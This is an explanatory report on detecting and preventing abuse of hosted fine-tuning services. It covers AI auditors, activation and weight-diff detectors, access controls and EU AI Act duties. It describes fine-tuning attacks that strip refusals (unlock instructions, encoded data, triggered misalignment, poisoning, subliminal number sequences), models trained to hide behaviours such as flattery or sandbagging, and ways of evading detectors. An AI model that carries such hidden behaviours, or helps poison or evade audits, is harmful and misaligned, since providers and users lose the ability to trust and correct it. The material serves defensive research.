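The auditor in the main experiments was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no extra training for the task. The researchers chose it over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to engage with some of the material. A provider that uses a commercial model as its auditor could have the same problem.

The auditor could use its tools in any order and any number of times. It could read training examples one at a time, or have a cheaper model read the whole file and summarise it in blocks of 100 examples. It could send the same question to the base model and the fine-tuned model and compare the replies. It could run a standard safety test, using the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, or adapt that test to what it had found in the data. It could also write and run Python code.

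Adapting the test means putting the harmful requests in the same form as the training data, for example by adding an instruction that accompanies every training example. In one audit of a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model fulfilled 10% of the harmful requests under an ordinary instruction and 84% under the instruction from the training data, so a fixed test would have missed most of the harmful behavior.

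The auditor then gave the base model the same instruction, and its rate was 0%, so the training had caused the change. Comparing the two models can also clear a customer of blame for faults the base model already had. In another audit, the fine-tuned model fulfilled 4.33% of the harmful requests and the base model fulfilled 5.33%, so the fine-tuned model's rate was not evidence that training had caused harm.

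### The thirteen jobs

Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune eight harmful and five harmless models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Two of the harmful jobs taught the model to stop refusing when given a particular instruction, and two hid harmful material in encoded text. One used insecure code to cause emergent misalignment, and another did the same but made the misalignment appear only with a trigger. Another used ordinary data with 1% harmful examples mixed in. The last used number sequences written by a misaligned model, which can pass on the misalignment even though the numbers look meaningless.

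The team chose these jobs because checks that look at one example at a time tend to miss them. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the eight datasets. In the dataset with 1% harmful examples, it flagged some ordinary examples but none of the harmful ones.

The harmless jobs used general instructions (Alpaca), a set of helpful replies (HelpSteer), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching. These cases were difficult too, because harmless data can weaken a model's refusals and insecure code looks suspicious whatever its purpose.

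For each set of tools, the researchers audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones. An audit flags a job if the audit's score reaches a cut-off. The table shows the share of audits of harmful jobs that were flagged when the cut-off limits false positives to a given rate. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful job scored higher than a randomly chosen audit of a harmless one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

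| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
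| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same four plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |
| Data, questions, ten audits combined | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

Questioning the models was almost useless without the data, because the auditor had no basis for choosing questions. From a few examples, it could work out an encoding, spot a trigger or recognise an instruction meant to unlock harmful answers, and then try it on both models. Summaries helped it find the job with 1% harmful examples, which it usually missed when it read only a few lines.

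The auditor caught each of the eight harmful jobs at least some of the time when it had every tool and a cut-off of 9. It did worst on the number sequences, and when it flagged that job, the reason it gave was often only loosely related to the real attack.

The choice of auditor also mattered. With only the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 flagged 16.6% of audits of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely elicited the harmful behaviour. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

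### What one false alarm does to the result

At a cut-off of 9, the auditor with every tool flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits (56.2%) and one of the 100 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1%. To avoid that false alarm, a provider would have to raise the cut-off above 9. Only ten harmful audits scored that high, so detection would fall to 6.2%. The simpler tool set, with the data, questions and the adapted test, caught 45.3% of harmful audits with no false alarms and ranked the jobs better overall.

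Detection at the 1% rate was 4.2% without Python and 56.2% with it, but the tool is unlikely to have caused this difference. At the 5% rate, the two sets of audits had almost the same detection (59.5% and 60.1%), and their ranking scores were identical. A few audits of harmless jobs with scores near the top of the scale could explain the whole difference at the 1% rate.

The true false positive rate is therefore very uncertain. If the audits were independent, one false alarm in 100 would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. But they covered only five harmless models, so they were not really independent. The researchers also set the cut-off using the same audits they used to measure the result. However, ordinary customers' jobs may be easier to clear than these five.

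Combining audits looks like a better way to reduce chance errors. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of a job and gave the reports to another auditor, which could investigate further before setting the final score. With only the data and questions, this raised the detection rate with no false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single audit with those tools cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average training job cost $120. Ten audits and a final one would cost roughly $11, or 9% of the average training cost.

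### How many flags would be right

Most customers are honest, so even a low false positive rate produces many wrong flags. If π is the share of jobs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful. With a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the auditor would flag about 6 of the harmful jobs and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be harmful, and about 4 harmful jobs would go undetected.

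The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common harmful jobs are and how often the auditor flags harmless ones, and nobody knows either number well. If one job in 100 were harmful instead of one in 1,000, about 36% of the flags would be right. If the true false positive rate were 5%, which the experiment cannot rule out, the auditor would wrongly flag about 500 of the 10,000 jobs, and one flag in 90 would be right. Even the tool sets with no false alarms could still have a true rate above zero, because a rate of 3% would produce no false alarms in 100 independent audits about one time in 20.

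### Harmless jobs that weaken safety

Some of the false alarms were partly justified. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The Alpaca model answered a disguised harmful request that the base model had recognised and refused. The auditor also objected to the teaching dataset because it could supply working exploits. Its objection to the protein data, which it treated as false medical information, was less justified.

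The experiment counts every flag on these five models as an error because the person who uploaded the data meant no harm. But a provider deciding whether to release a model may care more about the model's behavior than the uploader's intent. By that standard, flagging a model whose refusals have weakened is correct, and the sensible response is to repair the model rather than suspect the customer.

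Egler and colleagues point out, however, that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model. Such answers are not evidence against the customer's job if the auditor can get them from the base model too. An auditor that tries harder on one model than on the other will also produce false alarms, so providers should require it to send the same requests to both.

### What a provider could do with a flag

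A flag that is wrong 18 times out of 19 can't justify rejecting a job automatically, but it would help decide which jobs people should review. In the example above, reviewers would examine about 106 jobs instead of 10,000, and harmful jobs would be about 53 times as common among those jobs as among all jobs.

The auditor's written report makes human review faster. A reviewer who reads that a model's harmful-response rate jumps from 10% to 84% under one instruction can rerun the test to check. Weak evidence is just as easy to recognise. In the audit where the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the base model on the standard test, the auditor still gave a score of 6, based largely on speculation about the format of the prompts. Human review requires the provider's staff to read a customer's data, so the provider would have to decide beforehand who may do this.

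The provider could withhold the model until the review is finished. An honest customer would lose some time, but would be better off than the OpenAI customers who could not find out why their files had failed. The provider and customer could also use the delay to agree on a repair.

If a score falls just below the cut-off, a provider could release the model and monitor it more closely, using the audit to identify which instruction or encoding to look for in the customer's traffic.

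However the provider responds to a flag, it should keep a record of it. If each of an attacker's jobs had an independent 56.2% chance of being caught, at least one of three attempts would get through 82% of the time. Acting on the first flag prevents the attacker from trying again.

The team also expects attackers to write data that the auditor cannot interpret or that misleads it, although the team's own attempts to distract the auditor failed.

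### Auditors from 2026

Several methods published in 2026 examine only the models. An auditor that uses them never reads the training file, so text in the file can't mislead it. But without the data, the auditor has to discover what to look for.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is for an AI agent to identify a model's hidden behaviour. The study gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

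That tool helped mostly with models trained on documents about the behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, which are what customers of hosted services usually upload. Some tools made the agent worse, including one that pushed the target's activations towards honesty and cut the success rate to 22.3%. The agent often neglected a useful tool or could not tell evidence from noise, which may also be why extra tools did not always help in the 2025 experiments. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms.

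In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained a single adapter to make a fine-tuned model describe the behaviour it has learned. They first trained nearly 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, then used them to train the adapter. On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time, about the same as with the best tool in the original benchmark.

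The researchers also tested the adapter on nine models whose harmful training data was hidden in encoded text. In 57.8% of runs, one of five guesses correctly identified that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests, and this happened at least once for seven of the nine models. That rate is close to the 2025 auditor's 56.2%, but it has no matching false positive rate, and Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often reports behaviours a model does not have. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies from models that were deliberately underperforming and in 15.8% of replies from models that were not.

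Comparing the two models' outputs directly can reveal changes that a safety test would never look for. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied poisoned data that makes a model insert a chosen name or sentence whenever it performs one particular task. Their method first has both models read the same text and compares their next-token probabilities, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

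D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and D is zero when the models agree. The method averages D over the prompts for each of 141 tasks and picks the three tasks where the models differ most. It then samples replies and looks for phrases that the fine-tuned model repeats and the base model never uses. It flags the fine-tuned model if one such phrase appears in at least 60% of the replies for a task.

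Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models, and it detected stronger attacks more often than weaker ones. It wrongly flagged few clean models. The method needs no access to weights or training data, but it requires the affected task to be on the auditor's list.

### Looking inside the model

A provider can also compare the models' activations. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) calculates the difference between the two models' activations on a prompt, uses a sparse autoencoder to remove features linked to writing style, and takes the squared length of what remains as the score. (The tool is unrelated to the canary records used to test memorisation.) When 1% of the training data was harmful medical advice, the scores separated harmful from clean training almost perfectly, while a method based on generated text detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%.

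These results come mainly from a model with half a billion weights and one kind of harmful data. Parekh also tested three slightly larger models and estimated the smallest detectable share of harmful data for one of them at about 4.5%. A provider would need clean fine-tuned models for comparison, and customers' legitimate jobs vary far more than the ones in this experiment.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) provides a better test of false alarms. A script writes a one-page summary of the words most affected by a change in the weights, and a language model reads it along with a short brief on what the job was supposed to change. The harmful models wrote code that contacted the wrong server when a trigger was present. The language model flagged 40 of the 47 harmful models and 7 of the 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2%. The uncertainty range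 for that rate is roughly 0.9% to 4.5%, much narrower than in the 2025 study because the test included so many clean models.

The brief could help with jobs that look suspicious but are legitimate. When it included a statement that the customer wanted the change of server, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 models. A provider could ask every customer for such a statement. Dishonest customers would lie, but if an outsider had poisoned an honest customer's data, the auditor could check the model against that customer's statement.

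However, the weight summary is a poor fit for hosted services because many of them train adapters. The reviewer caught none of 48 harmful adapters from the weights, but it caught 41 when it instead read a comparison of the two models' outputs. Even on fully retrained models, Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a simple script reading the same page. Most of these tests used a model with 270 million weights, and none involved an attacker who knew the method.

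Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did test such attackers. They compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on versions of Qwen3.5-4B, and scored each by how highly it ranked a word that described the hidden behaviour. The best method, which used weights, put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. No method withstood every attempt at evasion, but the attempts that defeated the weight-based methods did not defeat those based on activations or outputs, and vice versa.

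That is a good reason to combine them. Hosted services may also be less vulnerable than these results suggest, because the evasions required control over the training procedure or the finished weights, which a customer who can only upload examples does not have.

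## Who may train, query and download a model

Some hosted services let customers write the training procedure or download the finished weights, which makes abuse harder for the provider to detect or stop. Access controls limit who may train, query or download a model. They don't depend on recognising harmful data, so they can still help when screening and audits miss something.

### Four platforms compared

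The table compares the controls on four services. A dash means that the position is unknown, not that the control is missing.

| Control | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start a job | Azure AI Users may train, only AI Owners may deploy | Accounts with the right permissions | — | Waiting list at launch, current rule unknown |
| Identity checks | — | Account credentials or API key | — | — |
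| Screening | Training data and finished model | Training data, as of 2025 | — | — |
| Weights downloadable | Not for serverless models | Unknown, but AWS controls the storage | Console had no export for language models in 2024 | Yes |
| Separation and keys | Model exclusive to the customer, own key optional | Own key optional | Separate project for each customer's training, own key optional | Separate adapters on shared machines |
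| Deletion of training files | By the customer at any time | By the customer, from its own storage | By the customer, from its own storage, but Google also stores a processed copy | — |
| Monitoring of the fine-tuned model | Real-time filters, and sampling after signs of misuse | — | Filter for copied text | — |

Some of these entries are based on documents from 2024 and 2025, and providers often change their terms. A customer with sensitive data should check the current terms before uploading anything.

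Microsoft separates permission to train a model from permission to deploy it. If its screening finds harmful content above a set severity in the training file, the job fails and the customer receives a list of the categories involved, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails this way, so a false alarm at this stage only delays an honest customer. Microsoft also does not share customers' training data with OpenAI, so OpenAI can't inspect the data when someone fine-tunes one of its models on Foundry, and Microsoft has to do the checks.

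On Bedrock, the training files stay in the customer's own storage, while AWS keeps the finished model in storage that AWS controls. By default, AWS encrypts the model with a key that the customer can't manage or audit. Customers who want a record of the key's use can choose their own key instead, and AWS documents how to set its permissions and monitor it. On Foundry, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, a customer's key adds a second layer of encryption to Microsoft's, although preview features may not support it.

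Google offers a similar choice of key, and Google Cloud's *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* shows that the customer can also choose the service account for a tuning job. An account with narrow permissions would limit the damage from flaws like those Unit 42 found. Google Cloud stores a transformed version of the dataset, along with the tuned model, in the region where the job runs, so a customer who must erase someone's personal data should ask whether deleting the original file also removes the transformed copy.

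Tinker gives customers the most freedom. Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights* reports that Tinker supports large open models such as Qwen and Llama and lets customers download checkpoints. Tinker also gives customers basic operations from which they can build most common training methods, whereas the other three services run the training themselves.

### Vetting customers

Identity checks matter most when a customer deliberately wants a model without refusals. If anyone can open an account in minutes, someone whose job the provider has blocked can simply return under another name. Suppose that the provider catches each harmful job with an independent probability d and bans the account, and that a new identity costs the attacker c. The average cost of identities until one job succeeds is

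E = c / (1 − d)

With the AI auditor's detection rate of 56.2%, E is about $23 if an identity costs $10, and about $11,400 if the provider demands a verified company that costs $5,000 to set up or steal. A 90% detection rate would raise the second figure to $50,000. Vetting therefore adds more to E on a platform that also detects abuse well, and detection adds little if accounts are free. The $10 and $5,000 figures are illustrative, and nobody has published what a convincing false identity costs on these platforms.

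Vetting also makes abuse traceable. If investigators connect a fraud campaign to a particular model, the provider can tell them who trained it. Account credentials alone are weaker evidence because they only identify the account that started the job, and someone else could have used a stolen key.

Some providers restrict access by a customer's history instead. In February 2026, davevoutila announced on Microsoft's blog that only organisations that had become fine-tuning customers for GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini by 31 March could use the extended training period for those models. OpenAI also began closing its fine-tuning service by excluding new customers. The companies presented these restrictions as steps in retiring old models, but such rules also stop someone from opening an account just to misuse one of those models.

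Identity checks wouldn't stop an honest customer from accidentally weakening a model's refusals. They also wouldn't stop an outsider from poisoning a customer's dataset, since the outsider never deals with the provider. They don't prevent a model from memorising secrets either. However, a record of who started each job could help a company identify an employee who had planted poisoned records.

### Keeping the weights on the platform

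A provider that holds the only copy of a model can filter its replies, watch for misuse, repair the model if it stops refusing harmful requests, and switch it off. These controls depend on queries passing through the provider's servers, so the provider loses them once a customer can run the model elsewhere.

Keeping the weights on the platform also helps when a customer trains a model on confidential data by mistake. AWS advises deleting the model, removing the confidential data from the training file and training a new model. Deleting only the training file would leave the confidential data in the weights. On a platform that allows downloads, the customer would also have to find and delete every copy of the model, including any that employees had passed on.

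How much a ban on downloads achieves depends on the base model. An adapter for a closed model is of little use without the base model, but an adapter for Llama or Qwen works with weights that anyone can download. If Tinker banned downloads of such adapters, a determined customer could train the same model on rented machines. The ban would still help against less capable or less determined customers, and it would let the provider withdraw a model after discovering a problem.

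Thinking Machines Lab also publishes its own model weights. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who downloads them and covers modified versions. The company can take legal action against someone who breaks the policy, but the policy doesn't prevent a downloaded copy from running.

Control over the training method also matters, because the attack that weakened refusals with a single mild prompt required reinforcement learning, which Bedrock and Tinker both offer. AWS requires extra permissions for such jobs because they run a scoring function, according to its *Access and security for open-weight models*. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has used Tinker to train Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning, according to Thinking Machines.

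Nobody has published a test of the single-prompt attack on either service. If it works there, screening only the training examples would probably miss it, because one mild prompt looks harmless and it is the scoring function that rewards compliance. Providers of reinforcement learning therefore need to review the scoring function too, and test the finished model.

### Roles and query limits

If a company separates the roles for training and deployment, one person can't both upload data and put the resulting model into service. An employee who wanted to leak records through a Foundry model would need someone with the Owner role to deploy it. That second person could also run a safety test before launch, which would catch some cases where fine-tuning had accidentally made the model stop refusing harmful requests. This protection disappears if the company gives everyone the more powerful role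 for convenience.

Limiting who may query the model addresses the risk of leaked secrets more directly. For example, a company could restrict a model trained on personnel records to the staff who may already read those records.

Query limits help only with secrets that the model has memorised weakly. Suppose a model writes a particular secret in a share p of its replies to a given prompt. The chance that an attacker sees it at least once in q queries is

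P = 1 − (1 − p)^q

If each query has a 0.1% chance of revealing a secret, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting it within 100 queries and is almost certain to get it within 10,000. A limit of 100 queries would therefore prevent most such leaks, provided the attacker couldn't open more accounts. But if the model reveals a secret half the time, the attacker has a 75% chance of getting it within two queries. Secrets repeated many times in the training data can leak this easily, and no usable query limit would prevent that.

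Hiding the model's token probabilities from ordinary users also stops attackers from using them to rank likely secrets. This has little downside for a chatbot, but may inconvenience developers who use the probabilities to measure confidence.

Roles and query limits do little to stop a customer who wants a harmful model, since that customer controls the roles and can pay for more queries. They also do little against hidden triggers, because an outsider who has planted one may need only a single query to use it.

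### Filtering the output

A filter on the model's replies can block openly violent or hateful text whether the customer deliberately removed the model's refusals, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened them, or an outsider used a trigger. The provider doesn't need to know the trigger, which is an advantage over tests that must activate it first.

Microsoft by default protects against risks including hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, copied protected material and prompt injection (instructions in the input text meant to hijack the model). The protection against copied material is relevant to fine-tuned models that reproduce books, but Google's filter for copied text let most of *Sapiens* through in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

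Filters are weaker when harmful output looks ordinary. Flawed code and bad financial advice may contain nothing that a filter for violence or hate would detect. Like scanners for training files, filters can block leaked account numbers by their format but tend to miss leaked names.

Foundry also lets customers configure the filters for each deployment. This helps a hospital whose legitimate conversations mention self-harm, but a customer who wants harmful output has an incentive to loosen the filters. A provider therefore needs some filters that customers can't change, or at least needs to review requests to relax them.

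### The argument from open models

Skeptics of these controls point out that anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that users can remove such a model's safety controls, fine-tune it for a particular task and run it without a commercial provider. A criminal rejected by Foundry could do the same on rented machines, so they argue that strict controls mostly burden honest customers.

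Someone who wants a model's help with offensive hacking or dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve medicine or weapons, may not need to remove its refusals first. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the tasks of either kind in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

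The usual reply is that closed models are more capable, so protecting them still denies attackers some capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this gap in cybersecurity in October 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

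Other estimates differ slightly. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months, so open models may be catching up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, but similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026.

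These gaps are between open models and the best closed ones, but an attacker can fine-tune only the closed models that a provider offers for fine-tuning. Those OpenAI still offers, such as GPT-4.1, date from 2024 and 2025. An open model as capable as the best closed models from early 2026 would be considerably more useful for hacking than these. The sceptics are largely right that a skilled attacker loses little if refused access to these older models.

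Google's service is a harder case because *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in May 2026 and is much more recent than GPT-4.1. Flash is a lightweight model built for low cost, so it may not be better at hacking than the best open models. The reply about capability would apply most strongly if a provider offered its best model for fine-tuning, which is a good reason to vet customers more carefully when they fine-tune stronger models.

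Even where closed models are ahead, their lead only delays attackers. A six-month delay can give software companies time to find and fix flaws with the stronger model before attackers have one like it, but older capabilities can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

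The argument from open models also applies only to people who are looking for a harmful model. Criminals can download GLM-5.3, but that doesn't help a bank whose chatbot stops refusing harmful requests after training on database queries. The bank's customers use that chatbot, so the bank needs a provider that tests it. A company whose dataset contains an outsider's poisoned records also needs this testing, because the outsider wants to influence that company's model in particular.

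The case for controlling who can query a fine-tuned model is even clearer for leaked secrets, because an attacker can't get a customer's private records from a public model unless someone has published them. A company could avoid giving its data to a provider by fine-tuning an open model on its own machines, but the model could still memorise the secrets and reveal them to users. The company would also have to do all the screening, testing and monitoring itself.

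### Legal responsibility in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A cloud company that only hosts a model may not meet this definition, so "legal provider" below means a provider as the Act defines it.

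*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that the EU AI Act does not specify when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the legal provider of the result. Under guidelines published in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), whoever modifies a model becomes the legal provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

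The Commission's main indicator of a significant change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the customer doesn't know and can't estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

For many language models, the guidelines estimate training computation as

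C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens used in training, counting repeated passes. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a closed model with 100 billion weights, which has systemic risk and whose training computation is secret. The file contains 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and the job makes three passes through it. D is then 15 million, and

C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10⁷ = 9 × 10¹⁸

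The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 370,000 times as much. To reach it with the same model, the customer would need about 3.7 billion examples of this length. The formula assumes that training updates every weight, so a job that trains only an adapter would fall even further short.

When the original training is known, the comparison is simpler because the number of weights cancels out:

C(fine-tuning) / C(original) = D(fine-tuning) / D(original)

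The customer crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. One model in the guidelines has 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its threshold is 12 trillion tokens, 800,000 times the number in the customer's job.

An ordinary customer will almost never become a legal provider by this measure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this is intended, so that companies can adapt models without taking on all the original developer's duties. The Commission expects the rule to matter more as companies use more computation for fine-tuning.

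The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much safety is lost. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. With 500 tokens per example and five passes, such a job on the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model would use less than one 200-millionth of the threshold computation. The guidelines call the threshold "indicative", so one could argue that removing refusals significantly changes systemic risk however little computation it takes. The FAQ applies the threshold more strictly, describing modifiers as becoming legal providers specifically when they exceed one-third. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

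It may also be unclear who has modified the model. A footnote to the guidelines says this depends on the case, and that control of the weights may be an important factor when someone fine-tunes through a hosted service. OpenAI could therefore count as the modifier when it trains a customer's version of GPT-4.1 and keeps the weights. In that case, OpenAI's existing duties would continue to apply, because the European Commission treats later development by the original legal provider as part of the same model. A customer who downloads weights from Tinker has more control and is more likely to count as the modifier.

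Responsibility is less certain when one company develops a model and another hosts it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. The host controls the fine-tuned weights, the customer chooses the data, and the developer may see neither. The footnote does not settle how to divide responsibility among the three.

A customer who crossed the threshold would have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes, summarising the new training data and having a copyright policy. If the model had systemic risk, the customer would also have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The legal provider of an original model with systemic risk already has these duties, and they cover risks from the model's use. Those arguably include the risk that customers will remove the model's refusals through the provider's fine-tuning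 service.

A customer can also become the legal provider without reaching any threshold. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's legal provider. A business should therefore read a foreign open model's licence before fine-tuning it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuned versions OpenAI will have shut down by then.

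A customer that stays below the threshold is still responsible for its product. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. A bank that puts a fine-tuned chatbot on its website must tell people they are dealing with an AI, and stricter rules apply if it uses the model for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act. If the chatbot reveals a bank customer's account details, the bank may also have to answer for the leak under data protection law, however small the fine-tuning job was.
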